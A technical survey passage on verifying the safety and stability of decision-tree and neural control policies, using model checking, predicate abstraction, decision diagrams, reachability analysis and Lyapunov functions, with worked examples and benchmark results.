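Many games and planning problems have a finite number of states, such as the positions of pieces on a board. If there are few enough of them, a verifier doesn't have to turn the policy into a formula. It can build a complete map of what the policy does:

1. Start at the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Add every state to which this action can lead, along with its probability.
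3. Do the same for each new state, until no new ones appear.

The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities and without any choices. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a robot collides with probability 0.1 at each step, reaches its goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. The probability p that it ever collides satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.3p, so p = 1/7, or about 14%. A larger chain has one such equation for every state, and the model checker solves them together. Unlike an estimate from test runs, the answer covers every possible run, and its only error is a small numerical one.

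*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that does this for trained policies, using the model checker Storm. In one test, a network had to cross a frozen lake on which it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The tool found that the network falls into the water with probability 0.18.

A tree has no special advantage here, because the tool only queries the policy for its action in one state at a time and never has to analyze its internal workings. A tree may return each action a little faster, but the number of queries does not depend on the type of policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to small networks whose weights a language model had written directly. In one run, the language model edited the weights until the network agreed with a set of optimal actions 98.4%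 of the time, but the edited network violated its safety requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and the language model corrected it after one round of feedback.

The number of states limits the method. Gross, Jansen and colleagues tested it on a task where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the model of everything the agent could do had 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Fixing the policy left a million states but only 29 million transitions. The tool built this smaller model in 52 minutes, and Storm checked it in about four minutes. On a 12 × 12 grid, with three million states, the check failed.

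Fixing the policy helps much more when it keeps the system within a small part of the state space. In a second *COOL-MC* paper, Gross (2026) studied a network that orders platelets for a blood bank, where stock expires within five days. The full model had 1,684,220 states, but only 5,209 of them were reachable under the network's orders. The probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days) was 2.9%. In about half of these cases, the stock had never fallen below five units before it ran out, so the staff would have had no warning. Under the best possible policy, the probability of running out would be about 3 in 10 billion.

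### Grouping states with predicates

Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states, too many to check one by one. A verifier can instead group states and reason about whole groups. In predicate abstraction, states that match on a list of true-or-false statements, called predicates, form one abstract state. Abstract state A has a transition to abstract state B if the policy can move from at least one state in A to some state in B. If no path of these transitions leads from the starting states to an unsafe state, the policy is safe. If there is such a path, it may be spurious, because its steps may not fit together into a real run. If it is spurious, the verifier adds predicates and tries again.

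For example, suppose that runs of the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with its two-leaf tree again start in [−0.95, 0.95], but that a state is unsafe only if |x| > 2. With the single predicate |x| ≤ 2, all safe states form one abstract state. That abstract state contains x = 1.95, from which the next state is 2.045, so the abstraction has a transition to the unsafe states. But no run from the starting set reaches 1.95, so this path is spurious.

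Adding the predicate |x| ≤ 1 splits the safe states into an inner and an outer group. From any x between 0 and 1, the next state is 1.1x − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1. The same holds with opposite signs for negative x. All runs start in the inner group and no transition leaves it, so the system is safe forever.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applied this idea to neural policies, using predicates supplied by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann) then derived the predicates automatically from spurious paths. More recently, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) extended the method to probabilistic systems.

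The type of policy also matters here because, to test for a single transition, the verifier must determine whether the policy chooses a certain action in any of a group of states. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) did this for ensembles of 5 to 30 trees in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Each tree scores every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total.

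Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver made for tree ensembles. Veritas searches for a state where the chosen action outscores the others by narrowing a box of states until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree. It accepts only constraints that limit one variable at a time, but planning problems also need constraints such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues solved this by adding trees that penalise the action wherever a constraint fails. If total scores always lie between −5 and 20, a penalty of −25 brings even the best score down to −5, so the action cannot outscore the others at a state that violates the constraint. The number of added trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, but most constraints in these problems involve only a few variables.

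The test problems included stacking blocks, transporting packages and a logistics task from Airbus. In the Airbus task, aircraft parts arrive by plane, wait on racks and go to a factory in a required order, and a state is unsafe if every rack is full. Jain and colleagues trained the ensembles to imitate neural networks, and gave each check 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks, except on some of the Airbus problems. They were often orders of magnitude faster to verify, and some checks took seconds for the ensemble but ran out of time for the network it imitated.

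The advantage over other methods was less clear. Jain and colleagues also translated the ensembles for nuXmv, a general verification tool that offers several algorithms. Predicate abstraction with Veritas did better than nuXmv on about half of the problems. The version of predicate abstraction built into nuXmv, which has no specialised solver, ran out of memory every time.

Predicate abstraction also works with continuous variables. Jain and colleagues used it to check whether a robot that measures its distance to obstacles ever drives into a wall. The true sensor equations are nonlinear, so they over-approximated the possible readings. A proof of safety therefore holds for the true equations too, unlike the proof for the linearised cart and pole.

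### Searching with decision diagrams

*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) avoids spurious paths by tracking the exact set of reachable states. It stores this set compactly as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the state variables, in which identical parts appear only once. For example, if x ranges from 0 to 7, it has three binary digits. The set of all states with x ≥ 4 then needs only one question, whether the first digit is 1, even if the set contains billions of states.

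The search begins with the set of initial states. In each round, it checks whether the current set contains an unsafe state and removes the states that have reached the goal. Then, for each action, it computes all possible next states from the remaining states in which the policy chooses that action. The policy is safe if the search ends without finding an unsafe state.

The difficult part is working out where an ensemble chooses each action. A single tree's leaf regions show this directly, but an ensemble can have a huge number of leaf combinations. Schubert and Höller tried several shortcuts. One stops adding up scores as soon as the leading action can no longer be overtaken. If it leads by 13 points and the remaining trees can reduce that lead by at most 12, those trees can be skipped. The most successful shortcut computes the policy's choices only for the states that the search has just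 reached, instead of for the whole state space in advance.

Schubert and Höller compared this incremental search with Jain and colleagues' method on 30 ensembles from the earlier work, again with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. The table gives some of the times. A higher number in a problem's name means a larger problem.

| Problem and type of ensemble | Trees | Predicate abstraction | Incremental search |
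|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld-4, boosted trees | 10 | 2 s | 3 s |
| Blocksworld-6, boosted trees | 20 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| Blocksworld-6, random forest | 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| Blocksworld-8, boosted trees | 30 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| Blocksworld-8, random forest | 5 | no answer | 10 s |
| Blocksworld-8, boosted trees | 20 | no answer | no answer |
| Transport, boosted trees | 10 | 1,075 s | 2 s |
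| Transport, random forest | 20 | no answer | no answer |
| Airbus logistics-6, boosted trees | 10 | 20 s | 1 s |

The incremental search settled 27 of the 30 cases and predicate abstraction settled 26, so the main improvement was in speed. The two methods differed little in speed on the smallest problems, but the search was more than ten times as fast on several larger ones. The only settled policy that was unsafe was the ensemble of ten boosted trees for Transport.

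No method was best in every case. Schubert and Höller also tried computing the policy's choices in advance by following combinations of leaves. This was usually slower on the larger problems, but it verified two random forests that neither method in the table could verify, including the one for Transport. Only one of the 30 policies remains undecided, the 20-tree ensemble for Blocksworld-8, for which the incremental search proved only that no unsafe state is reachable within 28 steps. Decision diagrams require every variable to be an integer within fixed limits, so a search that uses them could not handle the robot's continuous distance measurements.

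## Computing every state a tree-controlled system can reach

When the state variables are continuous, a verifier can follow whole regions of states, since it cannot list the states one by one. Reachability analysis does this by computing which states the system can reach from its starting states after one step, two steps, and so on.

### Split, move, check, repeat

The verifier begins with the set of starting states and repeats the following round:

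1. Split the current set along the tree's tests, so that each piece lies in a single leaf region.
2. Compute where the action at that leaf takes each piece.
3. Compare the new sets with the unsafe set, and stop with an alarm if they overlap.
4. Use the new sets together as the current set for the next round.

In the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u, the two-leaf tree sets u to −1 if x is above 0 and to +1 otherwise. Runs start anywhere in [−0.95, 0.95], and a state is unsafe if |x| is above 1. The first round goes as follows (a parenthesis excludes the endpoint).

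| Piece | Action u | Next state | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.95] | −1 | 1.1x − 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.945] |
| [−0.95, 0] | +1 | 1.1x + 0.1 | [−0.945, 0.1] |

Neither new set contains an unsafe state. Both lie inside the starting set, so every run is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step. The starting set is thus an inductive invariant, and one round of arithmetic proves that the tree is safe for unlimited time.

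The proof depends on the split because the verifier needs it to distinguish this tree from the one with its leaves swapped. After the split, only the swapped tree causes an alarm, since it moves the piece (0, 0.95] to (0.1, 1.145].

With further rounds, the sets computed for the good tree shrink towards zero, and from step 31 onwards they are always (−0.1, 0.1]. Every run therefore reaches the goal |x| ≤ 0.1 within 31 steps and stays there, although it never settles at zero.

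### When no new states appear

The new sets usually do not fit inside the starting set after the first round. For example, if runs start in [0.90, 0.95], the first round might give [0.89, 0.945], which includes states below 0.90. So the verifier keeps every set it computes and checks whether the latest one lies inside the union of the earlier ones.

By step 25, the union is [−0.083, 0.95]. The set at step 26 is (−0.1, 0.404], which adds the states between −0.1 and −0.083. The set at step 27 is (−0.1, 0.344], which adds none, so no later step can add any. The calculation has reached a fixpoint, and the union (−0.1, 0.95] is an inductive invariant.

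To see why this works in general, let X₀, …, Xₖ be the computed sets, and let F(X) be the set of states that the system can reach from X in one step. Each computed set covers everything reachable from the one before, so F(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xⱼ₊₁. If Xₖ lies inside the union U = X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁, then

F(U) ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ ⊆ U

and no run can leave U. If U contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

The argument holds only if each set covers the successors of every state in the previous set, including states the verifier added by approximating. Schilling and colleagues warn that the test is unreliable otherwise. Suppose a verifier computed X₃ by a separate method and found that it lies inside X₁. A real state in X₃ might match one of the extra states in X₁, whose successors the verifier might never have computed. Always computing the next set from the whole of the current one avoids this problem.

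For some safe systems, the reachability computation never reaches a fixpoint. A car that drives along a straight road at constant speed keeps entering new states, even if it stays in its lane. The verifier can sometimes avoid this problem by ignoring a variable such as the distance travelled, as long as neither the other variables nor the safety property depends on it.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

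With one variable, every set is one or a few intervals, and the calculation above is exact. With more variables, sets can take complicated shapes, so a verifier uses one family of simple shapes and encloses any set outside that family in a shape from it. This adds states that the system cannot reach.

**Boxes** are the simplest choice, and a test such as x ≤ 3 splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. But a box cannot represent a relation between variables, such as "the velocity is high only when the position is low". Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees around zero at each step, much as the position and velocity of a swinging weight rotate, and the starting set is a square with sides of length 1. After one step, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest box around it has area 2. If the verifier rotates that box and encloses the result in a new box at each later step,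 the area doubles every time. After eight steps, the real square is back where it began, with area 1, but the box has area 256.

*POLAR-Express* (2023), which presents a verifier for neural controllers, calls this accumulation of errors the wrapping effect. It can easily cause a false alarm. Suppose the square is centred on zero and a state is unsafe if either variable exceeds 1 in absolute value. The corners of the square are always 0.71 from the centre, so every run is safe. But the box extends 0.71 from zero after one step, 1.00 after two and 1.41 after three, so by the third step it overlaps the unsafe set.

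**Zonotopes** avoid this error. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, and it consists of all points

c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₘgₘ, where every ξᵢ lies between −1 and 1

A linear step s′ = As + b maps c exactly to Ac + b and each gᵢ exactly to Agᵢ. The turning square therefore stays a square of the same size. After two steps it coincides with the starting square, so the fixpoint test proves that the system is safe forever.

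The tree's tests make zonotopes difficult to use. When the square stands on its corner, the test x ≤ 0 cuts it into two triangles. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre and a triangle is not, so the verifier has to enclose each triangle in a larger zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot pointed out in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) that there may be no best one. The upright box around the left triangle and the whole tilted square are both zonotopes that contain the triangle. Both have area 1, twice the triangle's area, and neither contains the other.

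We can make the cut exact by adding an equation. In the tilted square, x equals 0.354(ξ₁ − ξ₂), so x ≤ 0 means that ξ₁ ≤ ξ₂. With an extra variable ξ₃, also between −1 and 1, we can write this as

ξ₁ − ξ₂ + ξ₃ + 1 = 0

According to *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020), one extra vector and one equation are enough for any such cut. The extra vector here is zero because ξ₃ does not move the point. But the description gets longer with each cut, and a long run may involve many cuts. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) extends exact cuts to curved sets and other non-convex sets, but the descriptions again get longer.

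**Taylor models** are useful when the environment follows nonlinear differential equations, which bend even a simple set into a curved one. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval, the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. For a simple example, let x grow at a rate equal to its own value, starting from some x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1. For times t from 0 to 0.1, the solution is

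x(t) = x₀(1 + t + t²/2) + r, where r lies between 0 and 0.00021

At t = 0.1, x lies between 0.994 and 1.216. For all t from 0 to 0.1, x stays between 0.9 and 1.216. The polynomial also records how each final state depends on the starting state, so it preserves relations between variables. The remainder does not record this dependence, and *POLAR-Express* notes that the remainder can still suffer from the wrapping effect.

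The best shape to use depends on the system. König and colleagues use boxes for the cart and pole, where the trees often switch actions, and zonotopes for a car in a valley, whose position and velocity strongly affect each other.

### False alarms but no false proofs

Because the computed sets contain every reachable state, the extra states can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

A tree can turn a tiny error in the computed set of reachable states into a large one. Suppose that in the two-leaf example the reachable states are [0.0005, 0.05], but the verifier computes [−0.001, 0.05]. The real states are all above 0, so they get the action −1 and move to [−0.099, −0.045]. The verifier's set also includes [−0.001, 0], which gets the action +1 and moves to [0.0989, 0.1], more than 0.14 away from every real state. The verifier has to track this spurious set in later rounds.

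König and colleagues observed the same effect with the cart and pole. The median excess of a box in a single step was at most 0.02% of its width, but the excess grew over many steps because of these additional pieces. To see how much this mattered, they took the part of the starting set that led to the first alarm, split it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box got past the step where the alarm had occurred, so the original alarm was false at that step.

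A programming error can still produce a false proof. *POLAR-Express* reports that another tool, CORA, computed sets for a 12-variable quadrotor that did not contain all the simulated runs. Plotting simulated runs over the computed sets takes little effort and can catch such errors, though perhaps not all of them.

### Violations between control steps

A physical machine moves continuously, but its controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds the same action in between. A verifier that checks only the moments when the controller reads the state can miss a violation that occurs between readings.

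For example, suppose a quadrotor must stay within 0.32 metres of its planned path and its controller acts every 0.2 seconds. At one of these times, the quadrotor is 0.317 metres off the path and drifting away at 0.098 metres per second. The controller tilts it so that it accelerates back towards the path at 0.98 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds the quadrotor is 0.322 metres off the path, and after 0.2 seconds it is back at 0.317. It exceeds the limit between the two controller actions, even though it is within the limit at both.

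The logical formulas of Bastani and colleagues describe only separate steps, so they cannot detect this kind of violation. Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm that verifies tree policies in continuous time. For each control period, it performs two operations:

- **The tree operation** finds the actions that the tree can take. Starting at the root, the verifier computes the smallest box around the current set and compares it with the test. If the whole box passes, the set goes left, and if the whole box fails, it goes right. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in two and sends one part each way. Every piece that arrives at a leaf receives that leaf's action.
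- **The environment operation** uses a Taylor model to follow each piece for one control period. The verifier evaluates the model over the whole period to get every state on the way, and compares these with the unsafe set. It also evaluates the model at the end of the period, and the result goes back to the tree operation.

A set stays a Taylor model and keeps its precision until it crosses a decision boundary. The verifier then splits it into two boxes and loses the relations between its variables, which Schilling and colleagues identify as the main source of error. However, checking whether a set lies inside others is easy for boxes and hard for Taylor models, so the verifier runs the fixpoint test only after a split.

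Even the states that share one action may have to be split into several pieces. Schilling's (2023) talk *Verification of AI-controlled systems* gives the example of a tree that outputs −1 when two variables have the same sign and +1 otherwise. The states with action −1 form two opposite quarters of the plane, so a box around the origin must be split into four pieces although there are only two actions.

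The tree can receive a transformed version of the state. In one of the test systems, for example, it receives the sines and cosines of the angles. The verifier applies the same transformation to the set of states, cuts the result, and transforms the pieces back. If a transformation has no inverse, the verifier pairs the entire original set with every action it found, which is safe but imprecise.

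### Results on four systems

Schilling and colleagues used a laptop to test their verifier on five trees distilled from neural networks. Their results table lists running times averaged over ten runs. These differ from the times in the paper's text, by a factor of more than two for three of the systems, so this section gives both.

| System | Nodes in the tree | What the verifier proved | Time in results table | Time in text |
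|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | It stays in its corridor and reaches the goal | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart and pole | 5 | The pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright forever | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, smaller tree | 7 | The free end reaches the required height | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, larger tree | 9 | The free end reaches the required height | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s | 16 s |

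The proof for the cart and pole is much stronger than the ten-step proofs in earlier work, and it uses the true equations of motion instead of a linear approximation. The limit of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees (the paper's text has "0.06 degrees" in one place, but the equations use radians). The verifier computed the reachable states for half a second, or 25 control periods, and the fixpoint test extended the result to unlimited time.

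It found this fixpoint only for the pole's angle and angular velocity. That is enough for a claim about the pole, because neither the tree nor the pole's equations use the cart's position or velocity. But the proof does not limit where the cart goes. In the standard task, an episode also fails if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre, and this tree might let that happen.

The acrobot is two linked rods hanging from a fixed point, and the controller must swing the free end up to a certain height. The acrobot's equations are highly nonlinear, and the proofs cover only two small sets of starting states, a single point and a square of angles 0.001 radians wide, both with the rods at rest. In the standard task, each angle can start between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, a range 200 times as wide, and the rods may already be moving.

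The mountain car is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The environment moves in discrete steps, so nothing can happen between checks. The proof covers starting positions from −0.505 to −0.445, 30% of the standard range.

The quadrotor's tree is by far the largest. The proof covers every starting position in a square 0.1 metres wide, with the quadrotor initially at rest, but only for 30 control periods, or six seconds. The planned path changes direction during the flight, so the system's rules change with time and the fixpoint test does not apply.

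### Comparison with the neural quadrotor controller

The quadrotor tree imitates a neural network from *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018). The network has two layers of 20 neurons and chooses among eight actions. To verify that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its path, Ivanov and colleagues had to divide the starting square into 16 parts. Each part took 11 to 59 minutes, and the total was about seven and a half hours. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree on the whole square at once, which was about 70 or 320 times as fast, depending on which of their times we use.

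Much of the difference may come from the tools. The verifier in *POLAR-Express* took 13.1 seconds on one of the 16 parts, which had taken Ivanov and colleagues 1,837 seconds. If the other parts took equally long, verifying the network on all 16 would take about three and a half minutes. That is between the two times given for the tree, so the evidence does not show that the tree is faster to verify with a modern tool.

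The same experiment shows why a good verifier for single decisions may do badly on whole runs. α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2025 competition for network verifiers, produced no answer within three hours when combined with a reachability tool. It can compute a tight range for the network's output, but not how the output depends on the state. The two-leaf example went wrong for the same reason when x and u varied independently.

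The tree and the network may also fly differently, because Schilling and colleagues trained the tree on 500 recorded decisions of the network. The network is also unusual because it chooses among eight fixed actions and therefore switches as abruptly as a tree does. Ivanov and colleagues had to follow every possible sequence of actions, which they considered the main difficulty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about networks whose output varies smoothly.

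### Where verification failed

JuliaReach, a general-purpose verifier, got stuck on the cart and pole the first time it had to cut a set. Schilling and colleagues found that it failed in the same way on their other systems.

The equations of motion were probably not to blame, since the specialised verifier uses Taylor-model software from the same project. The main difference is how the two handle the tree. For the general tool, Schilling and colleagues had to describe each change of action by a condition that combines all the relevant paths through the tree. With the three-leaf tree for the cart and pole, the condition for pushing left is

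θ ≤ −0.014, or θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201

The general tool must compare its sets with the conditions for every possible switch, which requires many intersections that are slow to compute. The specialised verifier walks down the tree and skips any branch the set does not enter. It also uses the fact that the action can change only at the end of a control period.

Schilling and colleagues' verifier failed on a harder version of the cart and pole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the cart has to swing it up. They tried this only briefly and do not say what went wrong. The tree may have been unsafe, or the computed sets may simply have been too large. Balancing keeps the pole close to upright, where the sets can remain small, while swinging it up takes the pole through half a turn and gives errors more time to grow. Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks they did verify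 are simple enough to solve without a decision tree.

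## Proving stability

A policy can keep a system within bounds forever without bringing it to rest, as when a robot keeps a pole balanced but never stops shaking. In the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with its two-leaf tree, the fixpoint computation proved that every run enters the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and stays there. But the state keeps jumping across zero, for example from 0.05 to −0.045, then to 0.0505, then to −0.04445.

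Stability requires the state to converge to the goal. As Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out, reinforcement learning by itself guarantees neither stability nor safety. The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function. (Barrier certificates, which do a similar job for safety, come later.)

### Constant actions cannot settle an unstable system

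Adding more leaves does not stop the shaking if every leaf holds a constant action. If the goal state 0 lies inside a leaf region, the tree takes the same action at 0 and at every state near it. A nonzero action pushes the system away from 0, while a zero action lets any deviation grow by 10% per step until the state leaves the region. If 0 instead lies on the boundary between two leaf regions, as in the two-leaf tree, even the smallest deviation triggers a full-size push that sends the state past 0.

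A tree with constant leaves can drive an unstable linear system s′ = As + Bu to zero only if the run lands exactly on zero or on another state from which the system returns to zero without control. If a run converges to zero, then s and s′ both tend to zero, and so does Bu = s′ − As. The tree has only finitely many actions, so Bu must be exactly zero from some step onwards. After that step the system moves as if it had no controller, and from any other state it would drift away again.

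Such a lucky run occurs if we give the small tree a third leaf that outputs 0 when x is near 0. From x = 1/11, the state moves to exactly 0 in one step and stays there. If the start differs from 1/11 by a billionth, the state misses 0, and its distance from 0 then grows by 10% per step.

Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, proved more generally that a controller cannot make every run of an unstable discrete-time system converge to zero if it receives only a quantised measurement, which tells it which cell of a partition contains the state. A tree with constant leaves has the same limitation, because its action depends only on which leaf region contains the state. Delchamps also found that ordinary linear feedback behaves chaotically when it acts on quantised states. The small example shows why, since the distance between two runs grows by 10%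 at every step where they receive the same action.

Such a controller can achieve at best practical stability, meaning that runs converge to a small set around the goal and stay there. Picasso and Bicchi (2005), in *Control Synthesis for Practical Stabilization of Quantized Linear Systems*, derived a lower bound on the size of this set when the available actions are evenly spaced. In the small example, the actions −1, 0 and +1 shift the state by −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on top of its own growth, so the bound implies that the final set is at least 0.1 wide. A three-leaf tree reaches this limit by outputting 0 when x is between −1/22 and 1/22 and pushing x towards zero otherwise, so runs end up in [−0.05, 0.05]. The two-leaf tree's final set is twice as wide.

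For many machines, a small enough final set is sufficient. The designer can shrink the set by making the controller act more often. The example approximates a system in which x changes at the rate x + u, with a new action every 0.1 seconds. If the controller acts every 0.01 seconds instead, the step becomes x′ = 1.01x + 0.01u and the final set shrinks to (−0.01, 0.01].

Zhou, Polyakov and Zheng (2024) showed in *Robust Finite-time Stabilization of Linear Systems with Limited State Quantization* that a continuous-time controller that distinguishes only finitely many cells can bring any controllable linear system to zero in finite time and keep it there. Their result relies on the idealised limit of infinitely fast switching, so it does not apply to a digital controller that holds each action for a fixed period.

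The practical remedy is to put a linear formula in the leaf around the goal. Suppose the small tree outputs u = −2x when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and still outputs −1 above that range and +1 below it. In the middle leaf, the next state is 1.1x − 0.2x = 0.9x. The push now shrinks with the deviation, and the state converges to zero.

### Lyapunov functions

Convergence takes infinitely many steps, so we cannot prove it by following runs. With a Lyapunov function, we can prove it by checking a single step from each state.

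Tedrake (2024) introduces the idea in *Underactuated Robotics*, course notes from MIT, with a pendulum that swings with friction. No convenient formula describes its motion, but its energy is easy to follow because friction reduces it at a rate proportional to the square of the speed. The energy stops falling only for an instant at each turning point, unless the pendulum is in a position where it can remain at rest. So the pendulum must eventually settle in such a position.

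A Lyapunov function V plays the role of the energy. It has to meet three conditions in a region around the goal state 0:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(s) > 0 for every other state s.
- V falls along every run. In discrete time this means V(s′) < V(s). In continuous time it means V̇(s) = ∇V(s) · f(s) < 0, where a dot stands for a rate of change and ṡ = f(s) describes the closed loop.

In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) compares V to a ranking function, which computer scientists use to prove that a program terminates. This function gives each program state a value that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

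For the small tree with its linear middle leaf, V = x² is a Lyapunov function. In the middle leaf, V falls to 0.81 of its value at each step. For x between 0.5 and 1, the tree outputs −1 and the next state is x − 0.1(1 − x), which is smaller than x but still positive, so V falls there too. The same holds with opposite signs on the left, so every run that starts strictly between −1 and 1 converges to zero. At x = 1, growth and push cancel and the state never moves, so the interval between −1 and 1 is the whole region of attraction.

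Even if V falls throughout some region, a run might leave the region while V is still falling. A level set, which contains all states with V(s) ≤ ρ for some number ρ, can solve this problem. If the level set is bounded and V falls everywhere in it except at 0, no run can leave it, because V would have to rise. The level set then lies inside the region of attraction.

### Sums of squares

With several variables, it is hard to check that V̇ is negative at every state in a level set. But if V and f are polynomials, so is V̇, and we can try to write −V̇ as a sum of squares. For example, 2x² − 2xv + v² equals x² + (x − v)², so it is never negative.

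A computer can search for such a decomposition by listing products of the variables in a vector m and looking for a symmetric matrix Q, with no negative eigenvalues, such that the polynomial equals mᵀQm. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently, up to small rounding errors.

Tedrake uses the system ẋ = −x + x³ as an example. Its state returns to zero if |x| starts below 1 and diverges if |x| starts above 1.

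1. Find a candidate for V from the linear part of the system. Near zero the cubic term hardly matters, so ẋ is about −x, and V = x² falls. With more variables, the candidate is V = sᵀPs. A suitable matrix P exists whenever the linear part is stable, and it is easy to compute.
2. Compute V̇ = 2xẋ = −2x² + 2x⁴. This has to be negative wherever 0 < x² ≤ ρ.
3. Look for a multiplier λ, itself a sum of squares, such that −V̇ + λ(V − ρ) is a sum of squares. Inside the level set, λ(V − ρ) is zero or negative, so −V̇ must be at least as large as the whole expression. Here λ = 2x² works, because the expression simplifies to 2(1 − ρ)x².
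4. Increase ρ as far as possible. In this case every ρ below 1 gives a strictly positive result away from zero, so the proof covers all states with |x| < 1.

Treating ρ and λ as unknowns at the same time would make the problem in step 3 much harder, so Tedrake tries different values of ρ in turn. Bastani and colleagues used another version that finds the largest ρ directly. It requires a multiplier λ ≥ 0 with

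λ(s) · sᵀPf(s) + (ρ − sᵀPs)‖s‖² ≤ 0 for all s

Wherever V is below ρ and s is not 0, the second term is positive. The first term must then be negative, which means that V falls. (The multiplier printed in their paper, sᵀΛs, makes the first term too small near zero for any positive ρ to work. Adding a constant to the multiplier solves this.)

If the search fails, the system may still be stable. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. One example is the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂. Tedrake still finds the method "surprisingly effective in practice" and suggests this is because, if one Lyapunov function exists, many similar functions usually work too.

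### A stable tree for the cart and pole

The tree and the network that Bastani and colleagues first tested on the cart and pole were not stable. Both could only push with −1 or +1, and by the argument about constant actions, no tree or network with that restriction could have brought the cart and pole to rest, whatever reward it was trained on.

Bastani and colleagues therefore copied an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a method from classical control, instead of a network trained by reinforcement learning. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the best controller is a linear formula that can be computed directly. The iterative version handles a nonlinear system by repeatedly approximating it along a predicted run. They had it plan 50 steps ahead with three rounds of improvement. Because this was slow, they switched to the plain linear formula when every coordinate was within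 0.05 of zero.

VIPER distilled this controller into a three-node tree with a linear formula in each of its two leaves, and the tree earned the maximum reward of 200. The sum-of-squares program took 3.9 seconds and returned ρ = 3.75. Its level set contains every state in which the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity are all at most 0.03 in absolute value. An algorithm that checks small pieces of the state space one by one ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region with only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

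The guaranteed box is small. Its angle limit of 0.03 radians is 1.7 degrees, while the standard task allows the pole to lean by 12 degrees. Ordinary episodes start with each coordinate between −0.05 and 0.05. The box covers only 13% of that volume, although the level set also contains some states outside the box.

The proof also applies to a slightly different system, because Bastani and colleagues replaced the true equations of motion with polynomials of degree five. At 12 degrees, such a polynomial gives the sine of the angle to within a hundred-millionth, but the proof does not account for this small error. The true equations have the same linear part, so the true system is also stable near zero, but the exact size of the region remains unproved. The proof also assumes that the controller adjusts its force continuously, whereas a digital controller acts at intervals.

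### When a run leaves the leaf

The sum-of-squares program analyses one linear formula, but the tree has two. Bastani and colleagues dealt with this by taking the leaf that contains 0 and computing the region of attraction Ũ that its formula would have if it applied everywhere. They then gave the tree's region of attraction as

U = Ũ ∩ (leaf region containing 0)

This formula is not correct in general, because a run can start in the leaf region, leave it on the way to zero and get a different action outside.

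The following system shows the problem. A cart has position x and velocity v, and the controller sets its acceleration:

ẋ = v, v̇ = u

The tree outputs u = −x − v if x ≤ 0.5, and u = +1 otherwise. Applied everywhere, the first formula acts like a spring with friction and brings the cart to rest at zero from every starting state, so Ũ is the whole plane. The formula for U therefore predicts that the tree succeeds from every state with x ≤ 0.5.

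If the cart starts at x = 0.4 with v = 1, it brakes but is moving too fast to stop before x = 0.5. It passes that point after about 0.11 seconds with a velocity of 0.85. The tree then switches to u = +1, which accelerates the cart away from zero. One second later it is at x = 1.85, and it never returns.

A level set avoids the error. For the first leaf we can use

V = 1.5x² + xv + v²

Substituting u = −x − v gives V̇ = −x² − v², which is negative everywhere except at zero. The next step is to find the largest level set that fits inside the leaf region. On the line x = 0.5, V is smallest at v = −0.25, where it equals 0.3125, so every state with V ≤ 0.3125 has x ≤ 0.5. A run that starts in this set cannot leave it, so it never reaches the second leaf, and it converges to zero. The starting state of the failed run, (0.4, 1), has V = 1.64, far above the limit.

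The same correction works for any tree whose tests compare one variable with a constant. If V = sᵀPs, the largest level set that stays on the right side of a test comparing sᵢ with c has

ρ = c² / (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

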